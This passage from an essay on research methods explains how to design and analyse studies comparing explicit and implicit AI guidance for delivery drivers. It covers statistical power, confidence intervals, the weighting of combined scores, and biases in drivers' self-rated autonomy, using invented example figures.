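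4. *Check understanding.* After each version, drivers say what the other van was doing and why. The designer should keep those who get it wrong in the main analysis, because a confusing version produces more of them and excluding them would flatter it.
5. *Fix both outcomes in advance.* The designer writes down the autonomy questions, the definition of a successful handover, and the largest loss of success that would be acceptable. Someone who tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has a 40% chance of finding at least one "effect" when there is none (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).
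6. *Test people later without the agent.* Drivers who have followed a screen for weeks may do worse on their own than drivers who had to interpret a van's movements.

The last step conflicts with the third because, if every driver uses all three versions, nobody can trace a later decline to one of them. The designer needs a separate group for each version, which takes many more people. With 20 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

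Sakib and colleagues' second study has the same limitation on a smaller scale. They gave six groups of 30 people different versions of an AI interviewer. People who could edit their answers felt more autonomous and competent. Re-recording was useful but sometimes frustrating, and having both options made decisions harder. These findings are plausible and useful, particularly the warning that offering both options can be worse than offering one. But with groups of 30, researchers will often miss differences smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations, so failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there isn't one.

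### An example with 60 people

The following figures are invented. Each of 60 drivers makes ten handovers with each version and rates her autonomy from 1 to 7. Ratings average 5.0 with implicit guidance and 3.9 with explicit guidance, a difference of 1.1 points. The designer first calculates the difference for each driver, and these 60 differences have a standard deviation of 1.6. The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one sample of 60 drivers to another, is

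1.6 ÷ √60 ≈ 0.207

and the test statistic is

t = 1.1 ÷ 0.207 ≈ 5.3

A value above about 2 is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval is 1.1 ± 1.96 × 0.207, or about 0.7 to 1.5 points. Implicit guidance almost certainly raised the ratings, and by a noticeable amount.

Drivers completed 76% of handovers with implicit guidance and 78% with explicit guidance. The difference of −2 points has a standard error of 2.5, so the interval is

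−2 ± 1.96 × 2.5 = −6.9 to 2.9

This difference is far from significant, but that does not show that implicit guidance preserved performance. The interval runs from a loss of almost 7 points to a gain of almost 3. If the designer decided beforehand that a loss of more than 5 points would be unacceptable, the study has not ruled one out.

To rule it out, the lower end of the interval has to be above −5. With the same 2-point difference, the standard error must then be below 3 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 1.53. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the study would need

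60 × (2.5 ÷ 1.53)² ≈ 160 people

If the true loss is 2 points, about half of all studies with 160 people will find a larger loss and fail the test. For an 80% chance of passing, the designer needs about 330 people.

More handovers per driver would also help. When people succeed about 77% of the time, luck alone makes the difference between two sets of ten handovers vary with a standard deviation of

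√(2 × 0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.19, or 19 points

The standard error of 2.5 implies that the drivers' differences also have a standard deviation of about 19 points (2.5 × √60), so almost all the variation in this example is due to chance. If the 60 drivers made 30 handovers with each version, the interval would be about as narrow as with 160 drivers who made ten. This works only if drivers don't get tired, and it doesn't make the sample more representative.

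### Why one score hides the trade-off

A manager who has to choose between versions may want a single number. One way is to convert the autonomy ratings to a 0–100 scale and average them with the success rate. The table adds the version without guidance and shows how the result depends on the weights.

| Version | Success | Autonomy (1–7) | Combined, equal weights | Combined, autonomy counts for a quarter |
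|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 61% | 5.2 | 66 | 63 |
| Explicit guidance | 78% | 3.9 | 63 | 71 |
| Implicit guidance | 76% | 5.0 | 71 | 74 |

With equal weights for autonomy and performance, no guidance scores slightly higher than explicit guidance. When autonomy counts for a quarter of the score, explicit guidance is well ahead, even though the data on the drivers are the same. The equal-weights score also puts the two versions only 3 points apart, although drivers with no guidance failed at 17 more handovers in every 100.

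A combined score also lets a gain in one outcome offset any loss in the other. With equal weights, implicit guidance would still tie with explicit guidance if its success rate fell from 76% to 60%. That drop might be acceptable in a game, but not if the load is medicine.

A plot can show each version as a point, with success on the horizontal axis, autonomy on the vertical axis, and uncertainty bars in both directions. Explicit guidance sits at the lower right, no guidance at the upper left, and implicit guidance close to the upper right corner. None of the three is clearly worse than another, because that would require the other to lie both above it and to its right. A vertical line 5 points to the left of explicit guidance marks the largest acceptable loss in success, and the bar for implicit guidance could extend past it.

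Managers still have to decide how much task success they would give up for autonomy, but they have to do so openly. Couriers and their employer may well disagree about how much is acceptable. A second plot, with one dot per driver for the change in both outcomes, can show whether the drivers who felt freer also missed more handovers. Ten handovers per driver are too few for this, because chance would scatter the dots by 19 points.

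### What a high rating can conceal

A person's own rating is the best available evidence of perceived autonomy, because nobody else can observe how free they felt. The rating is weaker evidence of autonomy itself, and sometimes it isn't an accurate report of the feeling.

Sakib and colleagues analyzed 18,285 Reddit entries and 17 interviews and found that applicants mostly accepted AI interviewers reluctantly rather than out of trust. Such an applicant may rate her autonomy as moderate because she has stopped expecting anything better. Repeated measurement helps detect this, particularly if researchers plant occasional mistakes in the agent's instructions. If a courier's ratings rise over a year and she still catches the mistakes, she has probably grown comfortable with the app, but if she catches fewer, she may have stopped checking or given up.

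Average ratings can also rise because unhappy people leave. Suppose 50 couriers rate their autonomy at 2 and 50 rate it at 5, for an average of 3.5. If 30 of the unhappy ones quit, the average among those who remain is

(20 × 2 + 50 × 5) ÷ 70 ≈ 4.1

although nobody has changed her mind. Companies should therefore follow the same people over time and ask those who leave.

People may also rate an agent kindly out of politeness when they think the researchers built it. Comparing versions of the agent removes some of this bias, since a driver who adds a point to every rating doesn't change the differences between versions. The comparison doesn't help if she guesses which version the researchers favour. Researchers can have a neutral person collect the answers anonymously, and they can include a deliberately overbearing version. If people don't rate that version lower, their ratings of the others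 are of little use. Reverse-worded statements can identify people who agree with everything, but Moradbakhti and colleagues dropped their three, including one about autonomy, because these statements fitted poorly with the rest.

Success can also raise autonomy ratings, as the link between autonomy and usefulness in the chatbot study suggests. To limit this effect, the designer can ask about autonomy before drivers learn whether the handover was on time. In the invented example, success can't explain the higher autonomy ratings for implicit guidance, because drivers did slightly worse with it.

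Implicit guidance could have the higher rating because drivers didn't notice they were being guided, though. The designer can check this as in the maze experiment proposed earlier, by explaining everything to the drivers after the last handover and asking for the ratings again. If the rating for implicit guidance falls from 5.0 to 4.1 and the rating for explicit guidance stays at 3.9, most of the advantage depended on drivers not knowing about the guidance.

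The explanation itself could cause some of that fall. "The van was steering you" sounds like an accusation, while "the van was showing you the quicker depot" sounds like help, though both are true. The designer should describe the two versions in equally neutral words. Letting drivers choose a version for a final paid round, as in the maze experiment, avoids relying on how they interpret a word like "initiative". But the choice doesn't measure autonomy alone either, because a driver may choose the display to earn more.
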